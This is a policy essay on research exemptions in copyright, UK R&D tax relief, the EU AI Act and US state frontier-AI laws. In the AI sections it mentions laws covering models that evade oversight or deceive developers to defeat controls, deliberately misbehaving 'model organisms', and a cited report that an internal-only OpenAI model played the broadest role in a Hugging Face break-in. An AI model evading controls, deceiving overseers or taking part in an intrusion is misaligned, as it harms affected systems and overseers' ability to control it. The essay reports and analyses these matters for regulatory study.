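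The law also allows temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which lawful uses of copyrighted works the ban is harming, or is likely to harm in the next three years. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An exemption lapses at the next round unless the Librarian adopts it again.

The Librarian of Congress adopted a broad exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. It first covered consumer devices, land vehicles and certain medical devices, and most of it took effect a year later. The 2018 round removed the list of devices. The 2021 round removed a condition that the research must not break any other law. Under that condition, a researcher could lose the copyright exemption over a minor breach of another law. Researchers can still be prosecuted or sued under those other laws.

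Research counts as good faith only if the researcher accesses the program solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of device or its users, and must not use or keep it in a way that makes copyright infringement easier. The device must be lawfully acquired, or the owner or operator of the computer system must have agreed to the research.

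This definition is partly a test of purpose, but much of it concerns conduct. An investigator can check whether a researcher tested a car's brakes on a closed track or a public motorway, and whether they reported the flaw or sold it to thieves. The definition does not forbid payment, so professional testers can use it. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted essentially the same definition when it told prosecutors to decline hacking cases against good-faith researchers.

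Until 2018, supporters had to make a new case for every exemption in every round, even when nobody opposed it. The Copyright Office then introduced a streamlined procedure, in which a petitioner who knows the field files a short declaration that people still need the exemption and that the facts and law have not materially changed. Opponents may object, but if they raise nothing substantial, the Register relies on the evidence from earlier rounds and recommends renewal. Anyone who wants a wider exemption still has to make a full case. The security exemption was renewed this way in 2024.

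That round also included a petition for a new exemption for research on generative AI. The petition originally concerned bias, and supporters broadened it to "trustworthiness" research, which includes testing whether a model produces discriminatory or otherwise harmful output. They feared that the security exemption might not cover this research, because a biased answer is not obviously a security flaw. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea.

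The Register recommended against the proposed exemption, and the Librarian agreed. Most of the models ran on companies' own servers, and researchers worried that the companies would suspend their accounts for breaking the terms of service. The Register concluded that these problems came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. This seems right as a reading of copyright law, though it left the researchers facing the same risk of suspension. They can try again with better evidence in the round due to finish in October 2027.

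### When a deadline brings scrutiny

An expiry date is most likely to bring scrutiny when the beneficiary has something to lose by missing it and must persuade someone who can refuse. REACH comes closest to this. In the spaceflight case, Congress decides for a whole industry, through unrelated bills and without an agreed test of readiness. More reports would probably not help much, because Congress already had two that favoured expiry when it began the latest run of extensions.

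Routine renewal can be reasonable. Security researchers gained little from proving the same need every three years, and doing so took time away from finding flaws. The streamlined procedure still lets an opponent force a closer look. It is a reasonable model for exemptions whose risks are low and well understood. It is less suitable where the activity is changing, because a declaration that nothing material has changed would deserve more checking.

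| Exemption | If nobody acts | Who must make the case for more time |
|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight learning period | The FAA may start to propose safety rules | Companies lobby Congress, which needs no particular evidence |
| Hemp pilots | They continued under the 2014 law; the 2018 law set an end date | States and growers had to persuade Congress |
| REACH product-oriented research | The duty to register returns after five years | The company must justify an extension to ECHA |
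| Copyright exemption for security research | It lapses after three years | Supporters must petition, usually with a short declaration |

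## Audits and penalties: what checks on UK research tax claims found

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), examines a random sample of companies' claims for research and development (R&D) tax relief to measure how often they are wrong. Few regulators measure this for similar statements, such as the short declaration security researchers can use to renew their copyright exemption, or the written attestations American virologists now make about how they classified their projects.

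The relief is a subsidy, so a company that wrongly calls its work research gets public money, which HMRC can ask it to return, rather than permission to do something dangerous. The error rates therefore do not show how often laboratories or fishing fleets misuse research exemptions. The method of checking a sample could still apply to those exemptions, as do some of the findings about people who classify their own work for a reward. Sampling requires a list of everyone who uses the exemption, which HMRC has because companies must file a claim to get the relief. The EU chemicals agency could draw a sample from its research notifications, but American officials have no such list for the TSCA exemption, which companies use without applying.

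### Who claimed and who checked

To qualify, a company's project must seek an advance in science or technology and try to resolve an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily work out. The project must also relate to the company's trade, and advances in the arts, humanities and social sciences do not count (HMRC, 2023). A restaurant that invents a new dish, for example, has probably not resolved any scientific uncertainty.

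Until April 2024 the UK had two research tax schemes, one for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and a less generous one, the R&D expenditure credit (RDEC), mainly for large companies. Companies classified their own work, and more than 90 per cent of claimants used a paid agent. About half of the small claimants used a specialist in R&D claims.

HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) shows how a claim could go wrong. An agent who knows little about a small restaurant persuades it to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the agent £1,600. A year later HMRC rejects the claim, and the restaurant must repay the full £4,000 with interest. The agent who called the recipes research loses nothing unless they refund the fee. HMRC does not regulate agents, though it can refuse to deal with those who behave badly.

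Officials could rarely look closely at such claims. The number of R&D claims had doubled from 43,665 for 2015–16 to about 89,300 for 2020–21, when HMRC had around 100 people working on R&D compliance. They assessed the risk of every claim, but about half of claimants sent no supporting information. Each of the 2,000 or so largest businesses had its own manager at HMRC, who could ask about a doubtful project. A company claiming £4,000 had no such manager, and a detailed enquiry could easily cost more than it recovered.

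### What the random samples found

HMRC first estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6 per cent of the relief for 2020–21. Its compliance officers then fully audited a random sample of 500 claims that small and medium-sized businesses had made that year, and HMRC raised its estimate to 16.7 per cent. For large companies, it kept using assumptions drawn from its other compliance work.

| Year | SME scheme | RDEC | Both schemes | Amount | Evidence on smaller businesses |
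|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% | £1.13bn | First sample, 500 claims |
| 2021–22 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 17.6% | £1.34bn | Second sample, 404 claims |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | £759m | Mix of second and third samples |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% | £493m | Third sample, 350 claims |

The percentages are shares of the money claimed. In its annual report of July 2026, HMRC also put the overall rate at 5.3 per cent for both 2024–25 and 2025–26, but it projected these figures from the third sample. It had closed only 61 per cent of the cases in a fourth sample, too few to use.

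Checks on suspicious claims could not have produced these estimates. In 2023–24, 77 per cent of HMRC's compliance checks led to an adjustment, whereas officers found something wrong in 33 per cent of the claims they reviewed from the third random sample. Targeting evidently worked, but treating the first figure as typical would have greatly overstated the problem. Assumptions, by contrast, had understated error among large companies. The estimated error rate for those companies rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per cent once experienced staff reviewed a sample of about 100 of their claims.

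HMRC had not analysed R&D claims systematically before 2020–21. The think tank Tax Policy Associates (2024) put total losses since 2013–14 at up to £10 billion, assuming that the loss rate had risen steadily from zero. This assumption is a guess, since nobody sampled the earlier claims.

In the second sample, 49 per cent of claims were fully correct. Officers disallowed 30 per cent entirely because no qualifying research had taken place. In the other 21 per cent, some research had taken place but the company had claimed too much. Of the value claimed by first-time claimants, 64 per cent was wrong, a much higher share than for other claimants. The share was 91 per cent for hotels and restaurants, compared with 15 per cent for manufacturers. These subgroups were small, so the figures are uncertain.

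Small claims were wrong more often, but claims for more than £250,000 of spending accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated loss in the second sample. Specialist agents made less difference than the restaurant story suggests. Of the value of their clients' claims, 28 per cent was wrong, against 21 per cent for everyone else. In the first sample the two groups were almost level.

### Mistakes, carelessness and fraud

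HMRC counted a case as fraud only if the officer found evidence that the claimant had deliberately misrepresented the facts to get money. Officers found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 per cent of claims in each of the first two samples. In the second, those claims made up about 5 per cent of the total value, while 26 per cent of the value was wrongly claimed, whether or not through fraud. Claims with signs of fraud could therefore account for at most about a fifth of the money wrongly claimed. The reports on the third sample do not give this breakdown.

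The remaining four-fifths include companies that did not take reasonable care, and probably some that lied without leaving evidence. But many owners may have believed an agent who told them their work qualified. An exemption that depends on self-classification can therefore fail badly even if few people set out to cheat.

Under a draft rule published in November 2026, taxpayers who discover an error in a return and do not correct it would face the penalties for deliberate errors (Financial News, *Draft HMRC rules would treat known tax errors left unfixed as deliberate*, 2026). This would make part of the problem easier to police, because HMRC would have to show what the taxpayer knew after filing rather than what they intended when they filed.

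### The reforms and the falling rate

Most of the changes came within about a year of each other:

- From April 2023, a company claiming for the first time or after a long gap had to notify HMRC within six months of the end of the accounting period.
- From August 2023, every claim had to be digital and come with a form describing the projects. The company had to name a responsible officer and any agent who had helped.
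- By April 2024, HMRC had stopped paying most relief into agents' bank accounts. More than 90 per cent of claims with signs of fraud had used an account in someone else's name.
- From April 2024, a merged scheme replaced the old ones, with a separate, more generous scheme for loss-making small companies that spend heavily on research.

HMRC also increased its R&D compliance staff to more than 500 and raised the share of claims it checked from 10 per cent in 2022–23 to 17 per cent the next year. From April 2023, the government cut the cash that most loss-making companies could claim under the SME scheme from about £33 to less than £19 for every £100 they spent on research.

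The SME error rate then fell from 25.8 to 11.1 per cent. Only the third sample in the table came after the reforms, even though the rates appear to improve steadily. That sample covered claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024, for accounting periods that had ended in 2022–23. The advance notice, lower rates and merged scheme did not yet apply to those periods, so they cannot explain the fall. The information form did apply, and HMRC thinks it helped.

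The form started in the same month as digital filing and the naming of officers and agents, while HMRC was hiring staff and opening more enquiries, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes. HMRC also changed how it drew the sample, which had previously covered claims for several years' spending. The samples are small, and the 95 per cent range for the SME rate in 2023–24 runs from 7.4 to 15.5 per cent. HMRC's previous accounts said that the 2022–23 rate was "not statistically different" from the year before, and the 2026 report says the same of the 2023–24 rate. The fall over both years is less likely to be chance than either year's fall alone, but HMRC has not published a test of it.

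Some of the improvement probably came from companies that stopped claiming. Companies made 83,240 claims for 2021–22. *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent* (Ingham, 2026) reports a provisional figure of 40,325 for 2024–25, from HMRC's statistics. The total relief still rose, to £8.2 billion. In the first year of the decline, the value of claims fell most among those for less than £20,000 of spending, and in sectors such as hospitality where HMRC expects little research. This could be because bad claims stopped, but also because honest small firms decided that a few thousand pounds was no longer worth the trouble of claiming.

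### What checking cost honest claimants

The Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body for tax advisers, wrote to HMRC in July 2023 that companies were already reconsidering whether to use the relief at all because defending a claim cost more than it was worth (CIOT, 2023). The institute thought high-volume checking was a poor way to judge technical questions about research, but accepted that the amount of error had led HMRC to try it. HMRC told the institute that 45 per cent of submissions of the form failed at first, and that about 15 per cent were still failing that November, according to CIOT's *R&D compliance activity and new compliance measures* (2023).

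In 2023–24 the average compliance check took 246 days, and almost a quarter of checks ended with no adjustment. A small company with a valid claim could therefore wait about eight months for HMRC to accept it. HMRC received 423 complaints about R&D that year, twice as many as the year before, and upheld 207 of the 475 it decided. These complaints were about HMRC's standards of service, so an upheld complaint does not show that officials had refused a valid claim.

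Companies that disputed the decision could ask for a review by HMRC staff outside the original team. Of the 251 reviews that finished in 2023–24, 214 upheld the decision, 33 changed it and fewer than five cancelled it. This suggests that outright wrongful refusals were uncommon, but the reviewers also worked for HMRC, and companies with little money at stake may not have asked for a review. *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*, from Cooper Parry, an accountancy firm that advises claimants, argues that companies withdrew many valid claims under pressure from enquiries. If HMRC counted these withdrawals as errors, its error rates are too high. HMRC also raises its estimates to allow for errors that officers miss.

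In a survey, six in ten small firms said they had cut R&D spending since the crackdown, the largest claim about harm from the checks (Ingham, 2026, *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown*). The relief also became less generous over the same period, so the survey cannot show that the checks caused the cuts. In May 2026, HMRC launched a free, voluntary pilot that gives small firms guidance on difficult parts of a claim before they submit it, according to *Research and Development tax relief update* from ACCA, an accountants' association.

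### How large a penalty has to be

For people who do weigh the odds, simple arithmetic shows how audits and penalties work together. Suppose a company gains G by mislabelling its work as research. The regulator audits a share q of projects, and an audit detects the mislabelling with probability d, so the chance of being caught is q × d. A company that is caught loses the gain and pays a further penalty F. Its expected profit from cheating is

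(1 − qd) × G − qd × F

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which means that

F ≥ G × (1/(qd) − 1)

If cheating brings a gain of £10 million, the audit rate is 25 per cent (the ceiling in the American virus policy) and an audit has a 60 per cent chance of finding the problem, the chance of being caught is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. The penalty must then be at least £10 million × (1/0.15 − 1), or about £56.7 million. Cheating would still be very profitable if those caught only had to return the gain and pay an equal fine.

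| Share audited | Chance that an audit detects it | Penalty needed for a £10m gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | £323.3m |
| 25% | 60% | £56.7m |
| 25% | 90% | £34.4m |
| 50% | 60% | £23.3m |
| 100% | 60% | £6.7m |

British tax penalties are far below the level this formula would require if HMRC chose its checks at random. The usual maximum for a deliberate and concealed domestic error is 100 per cent of the tax at stake. A penalty equal to the gain deters someone who weighs the gain against the risk only if the chance of being caught is at least one half, and HMRC checked 17 per cent of claims in 2023–24. The real deterrent is stronger than this comparison implies, because dubious claims are more likely than others to be checked and serious fraud can lead to prosecution.

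Raising the penalty is cheaper than hiring auditors, but it also deters honest researchers. Suppose 2 per cent of audits of genuine projects wrongly end in a penalty. With a 25 per cent audit rate and a £56.7 million penalty, every honest project faces an expected fine of about £283,000. A large company might accept that, but a university group would probably drop the project. Better audits avoid this problem because they catch more cheats and penalise fewer honest researchers.

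Very large penalties may also be impossible to collect. If the company in the example has only £20 million beyond the disputed gain, it can lose no more than that, whatever penalty the law sets. The regulator would then have to catch a third of offenders instead of 15 per cent, which means auditing about 56 per cent of projects.

### When the harm cannot be undone

When HMRC catches a wrong claim, the company repays the money with interest, which repairs most of the damage. The penalty is meant to discourage future wrong claims. A regulator who discovers after an outbreak that a laboratory misclassified its experiment can impose the same kind of penalty, but cannot reverse any deaths the outbreak caused.

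The formula also leaves out the size of the harm to others, since it compares only the company's own gain and loss. Suppose a mislabelled experiment is worth £10 million to a company and has a 1 per cent chance of causing £5 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is £50 million, five times the gain. A review that stops 60 per cent of such experiments before they start prevents £30 million of expected damage for each one proposed. An equally accurate audit a year later prevents only the damage that has not happened yet, plus any that companies avoided causing because they feared the audit.

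Fear of penalties will not deter scientists who sincerely believe their work is safe. If the pattern in UK tax claims held for dangerous research, these scientists would make many of the wrong classifications. A tax authority can tolerate some honest mistakes and recover the money later. Where one mistake could kill people, the likelihood of honest error strengthens the case for outside approval before work begins.

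## Where current AI laws exempt research

The main AI laws in the European Union and the American states impose duties such as assessing risks, reporting accidents and publishing documents, but none requires a company to get outside approval before it trains an experimental model. The laws differ in when those duties begin. A model typically goes through experiments and training, then internal use, then release. The EU's AI Act exempts most work before first use and, on some readings, much of the internal use. California, New York and Illinois have almost no exemption for companies' research, but companies do not have to publish their main reports on a model until release.

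### Two exemptions in the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research. Because the exemption depends on purpose, a model that qualifies can be in daily use for years and remain exempt.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model, including ordinary commercial development, until a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means first supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or for the developer's "own use in the Union".

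The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that tests a CV-sorting program on old, anonymised applications is still exempt. If it tests the program on current job applicants, it needs a testing plan approved by a national authority. The test can normally last up to six months and be extended once.

The company decides for itself whether it qualifies under either article and does not have to tell anyone. The Act resembles the American exemption for research chemicals in this respect, although Article 2 does not put the burden of proof on the company.

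Three recitals in the Act's preamble affect the scope of the exemptions. Under Recital 25, "product-oriented" research is exempt only until the product goes into use. Recital 97 covers when the rules for general-purpose models, the broad models behind chatbots, begin to apply. Recital 109 exempts people who "develop or use" such models for scientific research from the duties on model providers. The word "or" makes this exemption broader than Article 2(6), which requires both the development and the use to be for science. Pistillo thinks Article 2(6) prevails, because the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override the provisions it introduces.

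### Models that never leave the company

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this internal deployment.

In the December 2025 memorandum that compares the Act with REACH, Pistillo argues that the Act mostly does apply to AI used in-house. His case is simplest for AI systems, meaning models combined with the software, tools and permissions that make them usable. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, including the supplier's own use, and a company does this when it gives its European staff an in-house system.

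The EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market, but its article on scope does not mention putting a model into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company can therefore argue that the Act never applies to a model used only by its own staff.

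Pistillo answers with Recital 97, which treats a company's own model as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal model needs access to code, computers and data to be of much use, so the company will nearly always have built it into a system. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

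This argument is somewhat weak because it relies on Recital 97 to stretch the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", although Pistillo rejects using Recital 109 to widen the research exemption. The two positions are consistent if Recital 97 only clarifies the articles while Recital 109 contradicts them, but a company's lawyers would say that Recital 97 contradicts them too.

Recital 97 also says that the duties on models should not apply to models used only for internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, according to the same recital. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the most advanced models would probably not qualify for the exemption for internal use.

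Location may matter more than any of this. Putting into service means use "in the Union", and most frontier companies do most of their research elsewhere. If only engineers in San Francisco use a model, Pistillo's main route does not apply. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, for example when a company sends an internal system's research results to its European office. But that clause refers to systems, not general-purpose models, and the duties to assess and limit systemic risk fall on model providers.

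The European Commission's 2025 guidelines partly support the wider reading. According to Pistillo, their examples of placing a model on the market include one where the model is "used for internal processes". But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has not ruled on the question. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose summary of the memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), calls the question open.

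The question was still open the following autumn. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, cites a consolidated version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 and concludes that unreleased models "may" be covered and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The article starts from a July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had found that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

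The legal scholar Liane Colonna has raised a different concern, that the research exemption could allow regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges its work to fall under the lightest available rules. Article 2(6) makes this possible because it exempts a research model's output as well as the model. A company could use an exempt model to generate training data for a commercial one, and the Act would apply only to the commercial model, once it was released.

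### Three models under the EU rules

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its answers. OpenAI trained models similar in design to its old GPT-2 and forced most of their internal connections to zero so that researchers could trace the rest. Pistillo gives this as an example of what Article 2(6) exempts, since the models were small, built for the experiment and of little direct use in a product. The same goes for "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault under controlled conditions.

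Studying a commercial model does not exempt it, because nobody developed it solely for science. The exemption is less clear if the company builds a laboratory system around the model and uses that system only for experiments. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether the system could qualify when the model inside it does not.

**An internal coding agent.** A company gives its engineers an agent that writes and tests code for its products. This is not scientific research, so Article 2(6) does not exempt it. Article 2(8) stopped applying when the engineers started using the agent for their work, at least if some of them are in the EU. The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, which do not normally include writing software. The company's obligations therefore depend mainly on whether the duties on general-purpose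 models apply, and on Pistillo's reading they do. The company could reply that coding is a purely internal process, but that argument is weak if the agent writes much of what customers buy, and weaker still if the model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk.

A company might use one AI model to design experiments, write training code and check results for its successor. This is already happening to some extent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company's model Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

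The company could argue under Article 2(8) that everything model A does is development work on model B, which is not yet on the market. On Pistillo's reading, the article exempts work on a system only before that system goes into use. Model A is already in use, so it is not exempt, even if model B is.

Under Article 2(6), the company could argue that discovering better ways to train AI is science. Pistillo classes work on capabilities, products or the training process as product-oriented, and Kwon and Casper agree that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption. That seems the better reading if the company intends to sell model B. This reading is harder to apply if model A produces a general theory of learning that the company publishes and then uses in its next product. Pistillo concedes that a test based only on purpose becomes unclear in such a case.

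A project's size also doesn't determine whether it is scientific research. REACH reserves its lighter tier for small-scale research, but some pure science is enormous, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN. EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A company could cite both points to argue that a large, privately funded project is research, but Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act would still require research to be the sole purpose.

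### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws mostly avoid the question of what counts as research. They define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, including later modifications, and anyone who starts training one becomes a "frontier developer". Developers with enough revenue are "large frontier developers" and have more duties. According to the American law firm Jones Walker, New York governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the revenue threshold to match California's.

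| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
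| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Separate exemption for universities | No | Yes | No |

All three cover internal use by large developers. A company must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of internal risk, normally every three months.

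These laws treat the coding agent and the model that trains its successor alike. If a large developer trained them with more than 10²⁶ operations, using either one within the company counts as internal use, and the company gains nothing by calling it research. The small interpretability model is far below the threshold, so the laws don't cover it and no one has to decide whether it is research. The same threshold could also exclude a small model with dangerous abilities. New York's first draft covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, but the final law does not.

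In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement identifying itself and its owners. The duty to publish a transparency report on a new model starts later, and only if the developer "deploys" the model by making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself never has to publish one.

The definition of "deploy" comes closest to a general research exemption. In California and New York, it excludes giving a model to someone else for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds "researching" to those purposes. The exclusion helps safety by letting a developer send an unfinished model to outside testers without first publishing a report. But "primary" is looser than the EU's "sole", and the developer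 decides what the primary purpose is.

The laws also make an exception for tests of deception. Developers must normally report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They do not have to report it if this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, researchers would have to report such deception even when they had deliberately provoked it.

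Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether it has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass. But the audit should make false statements about internal use riskier, because the auditor also checks compliance with the law's ban on them.

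Penalties in New York and Illinois go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just counts as large, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. A fine that size would do little to deter a firm that stood to gain months on its competitors.

### A university model that moves to a company

New York is the only one of the three states with an exemption for a class of researchers. Section 1426 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium for New York research institutions, whatever kind of work it does.

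The phrase "to the extent" is a sensible limit. A university that trains a model for a study is exempt, but if it then runs the model as a paid service, that part of its work is probably not academic research. The wording does not settle what happens when a company takes over the model.

The March 2025 draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) made anyone who received the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model responsible for it, provided that the seller kept none of those rights. It also directed courts to disregard corporate structures that companies had purposely and unreasonably designed to avoid liability, if those structures would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The final text contains neither clause, and mentions transfers only where it requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements when a model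 changes ownership.

Suppose a university trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it to a company that has never trained one. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use the required amount of computation. If the company runs the model unchanged, it has not trained anything. If it makes small adjustments, the state could argue that the university's computation counts towards the company's total, because the law includes the original training run. The company could answer that it did not use that computation itself. The university might lose its exemption by selling the model, but it would no longer control how anyone used it.

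This gap is mostly theoretical for now, because few universities could afford such a model. The 2025 draft covered only models that used more than $100 million of computation, plus smaller models trained to imitate them. The exemption for Empire AI could matter sooner, since shared public computing is meant to give universities access to machines they cannot buy. The original transfer clause would have closed the simplest version of the gap, although a university could have avoided it by keeping a minor right in the model.

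The other two states did not need such an exemption for ordinary academic work, because the threshold already excludes it. A private university in Illinois that trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer, just as a company would. A state university might not be, because the law's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

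In January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill. They found three gaps in how these measures deal with internal deployment.

California and New York require a review before "extensive" internal use but do not define the term, so the scope of the requirement is uncertain. "Extensive" could refer to the number of users, the number of months or how far the company relies on the results. A model may also pass from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it. For example, fifty engineers might try it in March and rely on it by June. A test based on the purpose of use handles this kind of gradual change badly.

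The second gap is that companies assess models at particular times, while internal models change continually. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, adding tools and data. By March it may be able to do much more. Each change may be too small to count as "substantial" under criteria that the company wrote itself, so the company doesn't have to disclose anything new until its next quarterly summary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar weakness, because companies that sign it must update their reports after material changes in capability but decide for themselves which changes are material.

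Third, regulators know little about which internal models exist. Customers, journalists and outside researchers can notice problems in a public model but not in an internal one. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying results, and in California and New York nobody independent checks them. A regulator that can demand documents still has to know which model to ask about, and New York's disclosure statements identify the companies but not the models they use internally.

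Kwon and Casper also say that European regulators would receive only a general description of safety procedures for models in internal use, because the detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. This fits poorly with their view, which follows Pistillo's, that most internal models count as placed on the market once the company builds them into a system. If that view is right, the detailed reports are due for those models too, so how much regulators can see also depends on how the disagreement over scope is resolved.

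Illinois's audits will partly fill the third gap starting in 2028, and its protections for employees who report dangers may help sooner. Neither does much about the first two gaps, because Illinois copied the phrase "use it extensively internally" and lets companies set the criteria for substantial changes.

One remedy Kwon and Casper discuss is to base duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That would cover the coding agent whatever the company called it, but regulators would have to rely on the company's own account of how it used the model. Another is to apply the rules once the total computation a company uses to run a model passes a threshold. This would be easier to verify, although heavy use is not always dangerous. Kwon and Casper do not choose between these, and they warn that defining research too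 narrowly could burden legitimate work and discourage useful experiments.

### Federal bills

No federal law regulates frontier models in this way, so no federal research exemption exists. Congress has had at least two relevant bills.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As Kwon and Casper describe it, developers of advanced systems would have to hand over code, data and model weights for evaluation on request. The ban that enforces this applies only when a company releases a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company that used a model only in-house would have the same duty, but the bill provides no way to enforce it. In practice this would exempt all internal use, including uses that nobody would call research.

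The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, is closer to the state laws. Its definitions exempt no class of researchers, but they exclude from deployment any access given to a third party primarily to develop or evaluate a model. A large developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all, not just whether to use it "extensively", and pay for a yearly outside audit of its compliance with its framework. The bill counts a company as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. These thresholds would cover a research company with few customers that California's $500 million revenue test would miss.

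Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their provisions could return in other legislation. In June, UIDP, an association for research partnerships between universities and companies, expected a few parts of an earlier discussion draft to end up in the year-end defence bill.

President Trump has also issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names New York's and California's laws as possible targets. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard for now, because the companies they cover operate nationwide.

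### The exemptions compared

| Law or bill | Exempt activity | Classifier | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | Developing and using AI solely for scientific research | The company or university | No notice required; authorities can dispute the claim later |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before market or service, except real-world tests | The company or university | No notice required; duties begin with release or first use |
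| California SB 53 | No general exemption; sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment | The developer | Confidential summaries of internal risk, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Academic research by accredited universities in the state; Empire AI; sharing as in California | The university or developer | None for exempt work; otherwise disclosure statements, confidential summaries and incident reports |
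| Illinois SB 315 | No general exemption; sharing a model mainly for research, development or evaluation is not deployment | The developer | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and, from 2028, yearly outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment | The developer | Yearly outside audits |

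## How AI companies could stretch a research exemption, and why researchers need one

No public case yet shows an AI company abusing a research exemption under these laws, most of which are very new. But companies already do things that a stretched exemption might cover. They use unreleased models for everyday work, release products under research labels, build on data that nonprofits collected, and do safety research that also makes their models more capable. Much of this is legitimate, and a law that treated all of it as evasion would also stop useful research.

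### A research model that does everyday work

AI companies are well documented to use models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. No company has publicly told a regulator that a model in daily use was exempt as research, so this abuse is so far only a possibility.

If companies abuse a research exemption, it seems more likely that they drifted from testing into daily use than that they planned to. But they can recognise that shift if they want to. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. A company that separates testing from full internal deployment can record the date a model moves from one to the other, and without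 that record it could call almost any use a test.

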